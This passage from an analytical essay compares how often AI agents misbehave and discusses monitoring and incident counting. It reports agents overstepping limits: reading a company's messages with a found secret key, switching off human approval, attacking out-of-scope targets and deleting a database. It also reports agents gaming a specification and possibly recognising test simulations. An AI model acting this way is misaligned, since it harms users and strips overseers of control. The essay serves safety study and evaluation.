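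Astra may also have detected that the test was a simulation. Its output often raised the possibility and sometimes identified real flaws in the imitation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation. The Anthropic incidents are a reason not to rely on this, because those models wrongly described their surroundings as simulated.

### Better behaved and more dangerous

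OpenAI's most realistic comparison of Sol and Astra used 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had already given to its agents. OpenAI replayed each task up to the last step and had both models continue from there. Another program simulated the results of their actions, and a monitor flagged bad behaviour. Severity 3 covered acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at that level or above and Astra received 34, a reduction of 53%. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 30% and 70%.

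In one of the 34 cases flagged out of 54,218, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read the company's messages. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every permission available on three connected systems and turned off the requirement for a person to approve each action. Astra is a capable model, but it acted carelessly in both cases.

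At those rates, a company that switched from Sol to Astra and gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks would see a larger number of serious flags than before. That increase seems easy to reach with a model that does the work better. Each failure may also do more harm, since Astra can take over a practice network where Sol failed. That network had no human defenders and had a flaw that made it easier for the models to get started, so AISI's result does not mean Astra could do the same to any real company.

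Anthropic used the same reasoning when it compared Claude Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide, since good guides are given harder climbs. In the expected-harm formula, the chance of failure per use falls while the other two quantities rise. Risk doesn't have to rise as a result. If a guide becomes ten times more careful and takes on climbs that are only twice as dangerous, the clients are safer.

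Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider use by its own staff, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. A review that short leaves little time to test the model on tasks that take a day. The institute concluded that companies should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

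Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and from its successor, Opus 5.5, as "low". The higher rating does not necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 behaves worse. If a rating covers what a model could do and how people use it, as well as how it behaves, it can rise while behaviour improves. The ratings also don't show the size of the change, which could be 10% or tenfold.

### Careless, or competent at the wrong thing?

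Anthropic's reruns suggest a practical way to tell a careless system from one pursuing a wrong aim. Researchers can give the system the fact it failed to check and see whether it stops. A careless system will stop, just as a sprinkler with a rain sensor stops watering in the rain, but one with a wrong aim will take the fact into account and look for another way to achieve that aim.

Opus 4.7 seems to have been mostly careless. It assumed that a company with the right name was its target, rarely questioned this, and attacked much less often once it had clues to the contrary. Most of Astra's attacks in AISI's test also look careless, since stating the limits more clearly nearly eliminated them. But in a set of runs that AISI thought especially likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always considered what was in scope. It often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received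 an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

Mythos 5's behavior is closer to the competent pursuit of a wrong aim. As evidence of harm grew, what it wrote changed more than what it did. Its aim was ordinary, though. Anthropic found that the models in its incidents pursued no goal beyond their exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and did not try to hide what they had done. This is closer to the discovery route to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system finds a new and harmful plan for an old goal, and is not the strategic route.

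The Hugging Face attack belongs in the same category. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get a better score, which is specification gaming on a very large scale. Replit's agent is harder to classify. It did not lack information, because Lemkin had already told it not to make changes, but nobody has published reruns that show whether it would usually delete the database or did so by chance.

None of the long cyber incidents looked much like the AI that wanders off to read French poetry. The agents did so much because they stayed on task for many hours. This is weaker evidence against the forecast of Hägele and colleagues than it seems, because serious break-ins require competence, while an agent that loses track of its task usually produces a useless result that nobody reports.

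Their measure would also describe these attacks oddly. Count each run as 1 if the model attacks and 0 if it doesn't, where 0 is what people wanted, and suppose every run starts from the same situation. If the model attacks in a share *p* of the runs, its average is *p*, so

bias² = *p*², variance = *p*(1 − *p*), and error incoherence = 1 − *p*

At Astra's rate of 29.2%, the incoherence is about 0.71, so its failures would count as mostly random on this measure. Yet each attack was long and purposeful. Chance determined whether the model attacked, but had much less effect on how it carried out the attack. The critics on LessWrong were right that a high incoherence score is not reassuring about the runs that go wrong.

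### Counting incidents per task

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare because the number of failures means little without the number of chances to fail. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of exercises in which a model might have reached the internet and found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. The low rate in the records and the high rates in the simulation can both be right, because most of the 141,000 exercises presumably never put a model in a similar situation. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often its own work would put the agent in one.

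The incident rate per task also depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. On a 50-step job the risk is about 0.5%, and on a 5,000-step job it is about 39%. If longer tasks also make each step less reliable, as the research on error incoherence might suggest, the risk grows even faster. A developer could report a low rate per task and see it rise sharply when customers start assigning a week's work at a time. Incidents per thousand steps, reported separately for short and long jobs, would be more useful.

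Detecting very rare failures takes enormous samples. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, the monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, the level for acts that were part of a broader harmful plan. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent trials, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 54,218 tasks, that is about 1 in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 55 such acts daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, OpenAI would need about three million tasks with no cases, and a monitor that never missed one. The second condition is harder to meet with Astra than with Sol, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour.

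With good counts, researchers could test separately whether a stronger model fails less often at the same job with the same permissions, and whether total harm falls after its owners expand what it is allowed to do. Developers could publish figures for the same-job comparison now, since OpenAI's replays already produce them. Total harm is harder to measure because the data must come from customers, who may not notice a failure or may prefer not to report it. Aviation regulators addressed a similar problem by requiring airlines to report incidents as well as crashes. A similar system for agents would also have to count near misses, including runs in which a model broke into an account and then stopped by luck.
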